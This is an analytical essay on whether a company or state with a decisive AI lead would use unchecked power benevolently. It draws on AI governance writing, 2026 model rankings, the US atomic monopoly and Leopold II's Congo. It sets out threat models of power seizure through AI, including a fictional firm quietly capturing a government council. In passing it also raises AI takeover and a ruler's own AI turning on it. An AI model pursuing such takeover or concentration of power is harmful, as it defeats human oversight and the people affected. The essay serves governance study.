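# Would a sole AI leader with unchecked power use it benevolently?

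## The question and the arguments on each side

Companies and governments are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work better than people can. One of them might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and might then hold power that nobody could limit. Whether it would use that power well is a question of AI governance, the study of who controls AI and under what rules. Much of the worry about advanced AI is instead that people will lose control of the systems they build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses both the danger that AI might take over and the danger that the humans who control superintelligence might. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task.

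The main reason to think that one developer could pull far ahead of the rest is a feedback loop. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that the first project whose AI can do AI research would use it to build better AI, which would do the research faster still. A developer that began a few months ahead may end with a lead its competitors never close. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the loop may turn out weak, in which case no developer would keep a big lead for long.

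### What the terms mean

A sole leader is a company or state, or a small group controlling one, whose AI is so far ahead that no rival can match it. The leader gains power over others only if it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

Gaining unchecked power through AI would be hard. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, sets out what a decisive military advantage would require. The AI would have to bring a very rapid leap in capability. If the gains came gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity, and a state that saw the danger coming could sabotage or attack the project before it finished. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since nobody can dictate terms to a country that can still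 retaliate with nuclear weapons. There may also be an economic route. 80,000 Hours describes how a developer with a monopoly on AI could grow faster than the rest of the world until it owned nearly everything, though it calls such routes quite speculative.

Unchecked power is power that no court, voter, rival, employee or foreign state can limit or take away. A sole AI leader would not necessarily have it, because a company could lead the world in AI and still obey the courts. Katzke and Futerman doubt that courts could restrain such a company for long. They argue that an AI able to overwhelm foreign armies would also let the few people who control it overwhelm their own country. A coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

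A company's leaders might gain unchecked power without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional company, Apex AI, whose models learn to do AI research in 2029. The US government pools all American AI projects under a council. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, nearly every proposal that reaches the council and most of the news that reaches the public has passed through systems that Apex and one other firm control. The executives could seize the council outright but see no need to.

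Power is secure when its holder has no reason to fear losing it. Most dictators have had nearly unchecked power, since no court or voter restrained them, but it wasn't secure because their generals might overthrow them. A judge with a lifetime appointment has a secure office but narrow powers. Even a ruler whom no person could stop might fear that its own AI would turn on it.

Benevolent use has two parts, care and public spirit. Care means avoiding catastrophic risks, for example by testing a system before relying on it and stopping if the tests go badly. Public spirit means serving people who have no say. A leader could show one without the other. A junta might test its systems carefully and then use them to keep a country in fear. A company might be so eager to cure every disease that it switches on a system it does not understand.

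### Reasons for hope

A developer with no rival could spend an extra year on testing without losing its market or a war. 80,000 Hours counts the pressure to skimp on safety among the major reasons to worry about AI companies.

If AI creates enough wealth, a sole ruler could give most people a better material life than the richest have now, at little cost relative to the ruler's own fortune.

Autocrats censor and torture partly to stay in office. A ruler who could never lose office would not have that motive, although 80,000 Hours adds that spite and fanaticism would remain. Some people go further and expect that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder over time.

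Finally, the people who get there may be principled. They may have taken the lead reluctantly, because others were racing to build something unsafe.

These arguments support different conclusions. The absence of a race is a reason to expect only care, and only once somebody has won. Until then, the prize makes contenders less careful. Katzke and Futerman expect racing states to move resources away from research on controlling AI, and 80,000 Hours expects contenders to take bigger risks when losing means losing everything. Wealth and security are relevant to public spirit, but they show only that the ruler could be kind with little sacrifice, not that the ruler would want to be. 80,000 Hours finds the arguments from wealth, security and good character plausible enough to weigh, but not particularly compelling.

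### Reasons for fear

Ruthless people tend to win contests for power, and someone willing to seize a government probably has other bad traits as well. This argument applies more to a leader who takes power in a coup than to one whose company gets ahead by building a better product, which doesn't require a willingness to seize power.

People's disapproval has little effect on a ruler with unchecked power, because no one can dismiss it, sue it or vote against it, and few will risk telling it the truth.

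The ruler no longer needs its citizens, if machines do their work and fight its wars.

No one could enforce a sole leader's promises either. A developer may sincerely promise to share the benefits of AI while it still needs staff, investors and allies. 80,000 Hours argues that once a developer's power is secure, it would be strongly tempted to backtrack whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no repercussions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the rapid growth in AI begins.

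The case that the leader would be benevolent needs stronger support than the case against, because a bad outcome would be hard to undo. Strikes and uprisings have no force against a regime that doesn't need human workers or soldiers, and AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. An argument for benevolence therefore has to hold for the leader's successors too, for as long as the regime lasts.

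### Cotton-Barratt's two points

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt develops the argument about disapproval further than most. The title refers to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner dominion over others and corrupts those who try to use it for good. He compares the ring to a single AI project that gets so far ahead of everyone else that it could rule the world.

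His first point concerns how power corrupts. Most people, companies and countries partly want good things for others and partly want other things. Society rewards them for helpful conduct and punishes the opposite. They could fake good motives, but faking takes effort and others can partly see through it, so it is often easier to let the pressure change what they really want. A sufficiently powerful actor escapes this process because other people's rewards and punishments no longer affect it much, which leaves its worse desires room to grow. Its subordinates also hide bad news, so its picture of the world drifts from the truth. If it did questionable things while gaining power, it has also had practice in excusing them.

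Cotton-Barratt argues that it would not be sensible to hand the universe to any AI system people know how to build today, and he would be unhappy to hand it to a human as well. He suspects that a nontrivial fraction of people would do terrible things with absolute power. In his view, society works anyway because many people of roughly similar power influence and depend on one another.

Cotton-Barratt sketches this mechanism but offers no data for it. By his own account, he arrived at it by thinking it through and questioning language models about the prominent theories. How much it proves depends on why people behave decently. If they do so mainly because others reward it, isolation will wear their decency away, but if years of living among equals have made it a habit, it may last a ruler's lifetime. He grants that some humans might remain benevolent dictators indefinitely, but thinks it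 hard to tell whether there are any. He also concedes that a ruler with absolute power would at least no longer need to act unethically to gain more.

The other point does not depend on how the ruler behaves. If one organisation controls the decisive technology, everyone else relies on its goodwill, and Cotton-Barratt compares them to slaves with a kind master. He takes the comparison from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. On this view, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time.

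Someone who accepts this objection can agree that a sole leader would be careful and generous and still oppose the arrangement. The objection will carry little weight with people who care only about health, wealth and peace. Katzke and Futerman come close to Pettit's view when they suggest that the best case may be "enlightened despotism" if nothing can effectively limit superintelligence. 80,000 Hours raises a more practical worry, that a kind despot may never question his own moral views. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

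Cotton-Barratt prefers several AI projects to one. He argues that firms competing for customers have to pay attention to what customers want, and that each project can punish another that behaves badly, provided they do not collude. He calls his essay deliberately one-sided, and accepts that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option, since many separate developers may find it harder to agree on safety standards.

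### How close the race is now

There are several AI projects today. No firm is a sole leader, and the top position changes hands often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's 2026 analysis. The 17 changes are between models, so a company that replaces its own best model may add to the count.

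But the lead passes between companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026, and that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google as close to the frontier as it had been since February. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which scored 174, above the previous high of 169.

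A second index gives similar results. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month with a score of 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 17 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The three companies were then within five points of one another.

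Who leads also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' tests of robotics and of building 3D scenes. Arena ranks models by blind user votes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall on Arena in the week to 22 November, while Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh overall but first for building web pages.

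The nearest thing to a sole AI leader is a country, the United States. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from there. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Computing power is more lopsided. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Even so, a lead of several months falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, and rival companies share it.

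The gap could be larger than public rankings show. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released, so the best system in the world may not be ranked. A small lead would also matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to AI research as something that could accelerate progress, but they caution that the score is a single data point.

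### Four questions for every case

No sole AI leader exists, so the evidence has to come from situations that partly resemble one. The United States once had the only atomic bombs. Some rulers have governed without courts or parliaments above them, and some states have needed little from their citizens. Researchers have given volunteers power over strangers. AI companies and the US government have made promises about AI and sometimes come under pressure to break them. People have also imagined a ruler with a superintelligence that does whatever it is told. Each case differs from a sole AI leader in some important way, and four questions help show how.

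1. Who could stop the power-holder? Good conduct under threat of punishment is weak evidence about conduct without it. The answer also shows whether the holder had reason to feel secure.
2. Whose help did it need? A ruler who depends on soldiers, taxpayers or engineers has a motive to treat them decently that has nothing to do with character, and advanced AI could remove that motive.
3. What had it promised? The wording counts for less than who could enforce it and what a breach would have cost.
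4. What did it do? Care and public spirit need separate answers, because a power-holder may have avoided disaster and still served only itself.

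## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and used none in war afterwards. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. President Harry Truman supplied those sectors by air for almost eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade. Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs.

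Whether American restraint suggests that a sole AI leader would act similarly depends on how strong the American position was and why Truman held back.

### How strong the lead was

The arsenal was tiny at first. The table gives two counts, one from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a set of historical statistics. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

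| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The air force could not have used even these bombs quickly. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. A team of about 40 men needed two days to put one together, and in mid-1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The war plan of December 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than the country had by either count.

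In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if every bomb reached its target, that attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe, so the atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

Few Americans knew how many atomic bombs the country had. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether it had five or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never learned the number and never asked, according to The New York Review of Books. Voters and most officials could hardly judge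 whether the president was using the bomb wisely when they did not know how many he had.

The United States tried to gain diplomatic leverage from its atomic monopoly and mostly failed. Some officials hoped that the bomb would make Stalin more accommodating without any explicit threat. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman bombed Japan partly to impress the Soviet Union. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls that thesis overstated and reports that historians now agree that ending the war dominated Truman's thinking. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, did expect the bomb to strengthen his hand at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded nothing. Truman later claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum,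 but historians have found no record of one.

### The offer to give up the bomb

The strongest evidence of public spirit is that the United States offered to end its own monopoly. In March 1946 the State Department published a report by two groups, one led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the other by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. *Baruch Plan*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the technology and develop it for peaceful purposes, rather than a ban on nuclear weapons.

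Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to take the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed that the Authority manage or own every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, beginning with the supply of uranium and thorium (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). It alone would research atomic explosives, and it would license and inspect harmless work such as research reactors. Baruch thought this would make cheating easier to spot. An inspector might struggle to tell whether a national plant was secretly making bomb material, but if only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, anyone else's would itself be a violation.

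Baruch proposed adding penalties to the scheme for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and barring permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to shield offenders. Once the system of control and punishment was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its knowledge of how to make them.

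The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith, reported that June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans would reduce their arsenal only as each stage of control took effect, while the Soviets insisted on a ban before any serious negotiation, and neither side moved in six months. Baruch's clause on the veto was another obstacle, and other delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. On 30 December the UN commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The report faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

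Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would immediately have had to open its mines and factories to foreign managers and give up its veto over punishment for violations. The United States would have kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, and Baruch made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could have refused to ratify it. Nobody could have forced the United States to disarm at the last stage, which made it hard for Stalin to treat the promise to disarm as credible, whatever Baruch intended.

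But a better offer might also have failed. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. They had their own bomb project. The Americans had good reason to fear that if they disarmed first, they would be defenceless against a country that cheated. A sole AI leader that sincerely wanted to share control would face the same difficulty, and it would be greater if nobody else had anything to offer in return.

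### The broken promise to Britain

The United States treated its closest ally worse than its rhetoric suggested. Britain had begun research on a bomb before the Americans took the project seriously, and British scientists helped build the weapon at Los Alamos. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their work and promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

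Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, written mainly by McMahon. The Act put nuclear weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which was a check on the generals. It also barred officials from giving other countries, including Britain, the information needed to make weapons. Most members of Congress had never heard of the wartime agreements with Britain. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb.

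Britain's right to be consulted lasted a little longer. Leading senators learned of it in 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. Britain needed American economic aid, and in January 1948 it gave up the right in exchange for limited technical cooperation.

The promise could fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Roosevelt had died, and the legislators who overrode his secret agreements did not know what he had promised. Britain had no court to appeal to and too little bargaining power to insist. Truman's restraint towards the Soviet Union, a rival with a huge army, should be weighed against American treatment of Britain, an ally that depended on the United States.

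### Calls to strike first

Several influential Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in an early 1946 memorandum that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's atomic plants before they became a threat. The military board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests recommended in 1947 that Congress redefine aggression to include preparing an atomic attack, which would have let a president strike first.

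Air force thinking leaned the same way. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) explains that military strategy in the late 1940s aimed to win a war rather than deter one. Since no defence could stop every bomber, air power theorists reasoned that the safest course was to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground. As one general put it, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

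Others favoured an ultimatum. Churchill, by then in opposition, said in October 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it presented its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been jailed for his pacifism in the First World War, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give way, but knew the threat might have to be carried out, and thought even war preferable to a world in which several hostile powers had the bomb. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview.

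Russell believed that only a world government with a monopoly of force could prevent a nuclear war that might end civilisation. He wanted American dominance as a means to that end, and the American monopoly looked like the one chance to achieve it. A well-meaning AI developer could reason in a similar way and conclude that coercing a rival now would be kind if the rival's future system might kill everyone. So a leader's concern for humanity does not guarantee restraint, and can become a reason to abandon it.

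Truman adopted none of these proposals. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary Francis Matthews publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. Soon afterwards, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases. Truman then told Americans that their country did not believe in preventive war.

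### Why Truman held back

Historians have not settled why American leaders made the choices they did about nuclear weapons. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) concludes that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain those choices.

Truman's moral feelings certainly played some part. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, he refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces, saying that the bombs killed women and children and were not military weapons. *Containing the Atom*, an article in a student journal, argues that Paul Nitze and other officials deliberately developed a tradition of not using nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1950. But Truman had approved the attacks on two cities, and his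 generals planned to burn seventy more if war came. His scruples seem to have been firmest against starting a war. Gentile contrasts the air force's interest in striking first with an American ideal of not doing so.

Voters restrained Truman only indirectly. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japan, and large majorities wanted to keep its secret from other countries. But voters also demanded that their sons come home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Without a large army, the United States could not have occupied the Soviet Union after bombing it.

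An American attack would have been foolish because the arsenal was small and Stalin's troops could have taken much of western Europe in reply, which the Harmon committee did not think atomic bombs could prevent. This explains American restraint in the years when the bomb was scarcest and the temptation to use it against an unarmed rival was greatest, but it explains the following years less well. The Department of Energy's figures show 1,169 American weapons by 1953, many times the Soviet total, and Truman left office that January without having used one in Korea or started a preventive war. By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate with a few bombs of its own, so the later restraint does not prove that values were enough to prevent an attack.

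Officials also expected to lose the monopoly, though they disagreed about when. Groves thought it might last twenty years, while many scientists expected about five. According to Asterisk, these forecasts shaped policy across government, the military and science, and the Soviet test surprised even people who had predicted its date roughly correctly. Advocates of preventive war wanted to act before the chance disappeared. Other analysts argued that trying to hold the Soviet Union back would embitter relations just before it became equally dangerous. Expecting to lose a lead gives the leader a reason to make rules it would be glad to live under later, but also a reason to act quickly.

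The explanations appear together in NSC-68, a strategy paper that Nitze and other advisers wrote for Truman in early 1950. NSC-68 rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet government capitulate. Values and military weakness both favored restraint, so the monopoly period doesn't show which would have decided policy if they had conflicted. An AI leader with unchecked power and a decisive strategic advantage would face that conflict, because weakness would no longer be a reason for restraint. Restraint by an elected government with a weak and temporary lead is therefore poor evidence of how such a leader would behave.

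### The Bikini tests and the secret injections

Congress, allies and the press closely watched Truman's decisions about war and peace. American officials treated people worse when few others were watching or when those people had no say.

In March 1946 the US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands that the United States had captured from Japan. An officer had asked them to give it up for the good of mankind, and they expected to return. In July the navy exploded two bombs there, one in the air and one under water, among more than 90 target ships. The underwater explosion drenched the ships in radioactive spray, and the navy sent sailors aboard to scrub them. The scrubbing had little success, and it continued until the navy's chief adviser on radiation safety, Stafford Warren, insisted that it stop. The government cancelled a third test.

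The navy invited reporters and foreign observers, including Soviet ones, to the 1946 tests, but this publicity did not protect the islanders. They nearly starved on the first atoll the navy moved them to, and those who returned to Bikini decades later had to leave again in 1978 because of radiation. Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* puts American compensation to Marshall Islanders since 1956 at at least $759 million, for damage from all the nuclear tests there, most of which were later and larger than those of 1946.

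Doctors working for the bomb project began injecting hospital patients with radioactive metals before the monopoly and continued during it. They wanted to know how the body absorbs and excretes these metals, so that they could protect workers in the weapons plants. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found in its *ACHRE Report* (1995) that the doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium between 1945 and 1947. The doctors did not expect any of the patients to benefit. The committee thought it likely that only the polonium patients had agreed to take part in such an experiment. The evidence is incomplete, and one committee member read it differently.

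The doctors took some care over the danger. In Chicago, where they gave the largest doses of plutonium, they chose only dying patients who would not live long enough to get cancer from it. Elsewhere they were less careful. Some patients had been misdiagnosed, and a few were still alive more than twenty years later. At the hospital in Rochester, New York, doctors gave patients uranium to find the dose at which it began to do detectable harm. The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had injured anyone.

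The monopoly did not cause this conduct, since many doctors of the 1940s experimented on patients without telling them, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments acknowledged. The new Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about it is more revealing. When the commission took over the bomb project in January 1947, its officials learned of the injections and considered publishing a report on two of the patients. They classified the report after a reviewer warned that publication could bring a "devastating lawsuit". The committee concluded that they did so to avoid legal liability and bad publicity, not to keep information from a foreign power. That April the commission wrote in a memo that no document on human experiments should be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion", as reported in the Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994).

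Fear of the courts also led to a better rule, at least on paper. In the same month, the commission's general manager wrote that doctors should experiment on a patient only if the treatment might help and two doctors certified that the patient had understood and agreed. Doctors had already injected 17 patients with plutonium without meeting either condition. The eighteenth, Elmer Allen, received his injection in July 1947. Two doctors certified his consent, but the committee doubted that anyone had told him the injection could not help him. From 1953 to 1957, doctors in Boston injected uranium into 11 more patients, including an unconscious, unidentified man.

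The deception continued for decades after the monopoly ended. In 1973 officials re-examined surviving patients, hid the purpose from them, and told relatives of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment. Most Americans learned of the injections only in December 1993, when, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opened her department's records. She also disclosed 204 secret nuclear tests. President Bill Clinton then set up the committee, which judged that the secrecy had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

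Officials concealed the experiments in 1947 because they could still lose a lawsuit, and later officials disclosed them because a new administration wanted to regain the public's trust. A sole leader with unchecked power would have no reason to fear lawsuits or to regain the public's trust.

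## Rulers without checks: Leopold II and the record of autocrats

Truman answered to Congress and to voters throughout the atomic monopoly. Leopold II, King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, was a constitutional monarch who answered to a parliament in Belgium. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and there he answered to almost nobody. He ruled both countries at the same time, so his character alone cannot explain why he ruled them so differently.

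### The promises of 1876 to 1885

In September 1876 Leopold invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and told them that bringing civilisation to central Africa would be a crusade worthy of an age of progress. The delegates founded the International African Association and made him its chairman. Its declared aims were to set up bases for explorers and to help end the slave trade. Leopold was franker in private, telling his ambassador in London in 1877 that he did not want to miss the chance of a slice of "this magnificent African cake".

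Other governments believed the public version or found it convenient to accept. Britain, France and Germany distrusted one another's ambitions in Africa, and each could accept Leopold in the middle of the continent. According to the economics site VoxEU, he promised in return to end the slave trade and keep the Congo open to traders of every nationality. The treaty that closed the Berlin Conference in February 1885 also committed every power with authority in the region to protect the African population and improve its living conditions, but it set no penalty for failing to do so.

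Leopold had to maintain a government in the Congo to keep his title to it, which proved costly. In 1891 and 1892 he declared all land, and any raw materials on it, to be the property of the state. The economists Lowes and Montero point out in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that this went against the spirit of the Berlin agreement. He then gave private companies the sole right to exploit large areas, known as concessions. The recent invention of the pneumatic tyre had created a huge demand for rubber. Two companies, Abir and Anversoise, received the forests of the northern Congo in 1892, and Leopold was the majority stakeholder in both.

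Leopold did keep part of his promise about slavery. His soldiers defeated the slave traders of the eastern Congo in the early 1890s, although the war also gave him a region rich in ivory. In the same years his government began forcing its own subjects to work.

### How the rubber quotas worked

The companies collected rubber as a tax. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the grown men in the surrounding villages and set quotas of about four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. The rubber came from a delicate vine, and as villagers used up the vines near home, they had to go farther to find more. Around Baringa, men spent about ten of every 14 days in the forest. Their villages also had to feed the post.

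Armed guards, called sentries, enforced the quotas. The companies recruited them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be more willing to hurt the villagers. A post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. They whipped men who fell short, held their relatives hostage or killed them. In July 1902 one post imprisoned 44 chiefs from the surrounding villages. Sentries degraded or killed chiefs who resisted, and a head sentry then ran the village in their place.

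Officers demanded a human hand for every bullet as proof that soldiers were not wasting ammunition. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) explains how this rule encouraged more mutilation. The men of the Force Publique, the state's own army, earned low wages and depended on commissions, which rose with the rubber they brought in and the "rebels" they killed. They began cutting off hands indiscriminately, including those of children and living people.

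Leopold never visited the Congo, and he didn't need to order any mutilations. Agents earned more when they collected more rubber, soldiers earned more when they delivered more hands, and the people they hurt could not sue, dismiss or vote against any of them. Lowes and Montero conclude that his government objected to the violence in principle but allowed and encouraged it in practice.

The death toll is uncertain. The journalist Adam Hochschild made ten million the best-known figure, and Bueno de Mesquita repeats it as the number Leopold's regime may have killed. Lowes and Montero give the same figure, about half the population, for 1880 to 1920, a period that begins before the Free State and ends twelve years after it. There was no census until the 1920s, so any estimate depends on a guess about how many people lived there in 1880. Published estimates run from about one million to 15 million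 and combine several causes of death. Sentries shot many people, but hunger and disease probably killed more, because men who spent their time collecting rubber could not tend their fields and malnourished people caught sleeping sickness more easily.

The political scientist Bruce Gilley, quoted on the blog Isegoria, calls Hochschild's book a hoax. He objects that the Free State was a short-term arrangement in the absence of colonial government, and that equating it with western colonialism is deceitful. His objection concerns how to judge colonialism, but the absence of a colonial government makes the case useful for studying what a ruler does with nobody above him.

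### How outsiders ended it

Edmund Morel, a clerk at a British shipping firm, noticed in the late 1890s that ships from the Congo arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back with little except weapons. He concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese for the rubber, and became a full-time campaigner. In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement travelled through the rubber districts and took down testimony, including from a person who had seen sentries kill both parents as a child. Britain published his report in 1904. A commission that Leopold appointed to clear his name confirmed the main charges in 1905, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament voted to annex the Congo.

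Leopold profited from the settlement. Belgium took over the Free State's debts and promised him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Before the handover, his officials spent about a week burning the Free State's records, which is one reason historians still disagree about the death toll.

Nobody inside the Congo could stop Leopold, but he needed foreign governments to recognise his title, had borrowed from the Belgian state, and lived in a country whose parliament could act against him. Even so, Belgium annexed the Congo only about 16 years after his decrees. By then its most profitable years were over. Lowes and Montero report that collectors had nearly exhausted the rubber vines of the upper Congo by 1905, and that Abir and Anversoise left in 1906. A sole AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore foreign governments, and it might never let a clerk see records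 like the shipping lists that helped expose Leopold.

### The same king in Belgium

Bueno de Mesquita describes Leopold as a different ruler in Belgium than in the Congo. Belgium gave workers the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large programme of roads and railways to reduce unemployment. He also backed an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from working and limited older children to a twelve-hour day. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with helping to bring in votes for all men, proportional representation and compulsory primary schooling. Belgian energy use grew faster during his reign than its long-term trend.

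This gives Leopold too much credit in places. Compulsory schooling came only in 1914, after his death. The 1893 reform gave every man a vote, with extra votes for men with property or education, and parliament passed it during a general strike. The public works of 1886 followed riots in which soldiers shot strikers. Energy use would have grown quickly under almost any king of an industrialising country.

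These corrections support Bueno de Mesquita's explanation but weaken his experiment. They suggest that pressure from workers and voters produced the reforms, as he would expect. But ministers and parliament made Belgian law, whereas Leopold set policy in the Congo himself. In Belgium he could delay a bill, and he twice removed a cabinet whose policies he disliked, but he could not have introduced forced labour in Flanders if he had wanted to. The contrast is therefore good evidence that a parliament protected Belgians from Leopold, but much weaker evidence that it made him a better man. He complained openly that the constitution tied his hands, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks the Congo came closer to showing who he really was.

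### Rulers serve the people they need

Bueno de Mesquita uses the contrast to illustrate selectorate theory, which he developed with Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and some chance of sharing the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Both groups are large in a democracy, while a dictator who rigs elections has a large selectorate and a tiny winning coalition.

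The number of people a ruler needs to stay in power determines how he spends money. Suppose he has 100 million francs. If he needs only 100 officers, he can give each of them a million. If he needs two million voters, the same money comes to 50 francs each, and they would gain more from a railway or a police force that everyone can use. A ruler who needs many people therefore has to govern well, whether or not he cares about them.

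The ratio between the two groups determines how loyal the supporters are. If the ruler picked his 100 officers from 100,000 candidates, an officer who helps a rival to power has perhaps one chance in a thousand of keeping his place. He will put up with a great deal before he takes that risk, and the ruler can keep most of the remaining money. Voters who change sides lose little, so a democratic leader has to spend nearly everything to keep them happy. The theory implies that bad autocrats last longer in office than good democrats.

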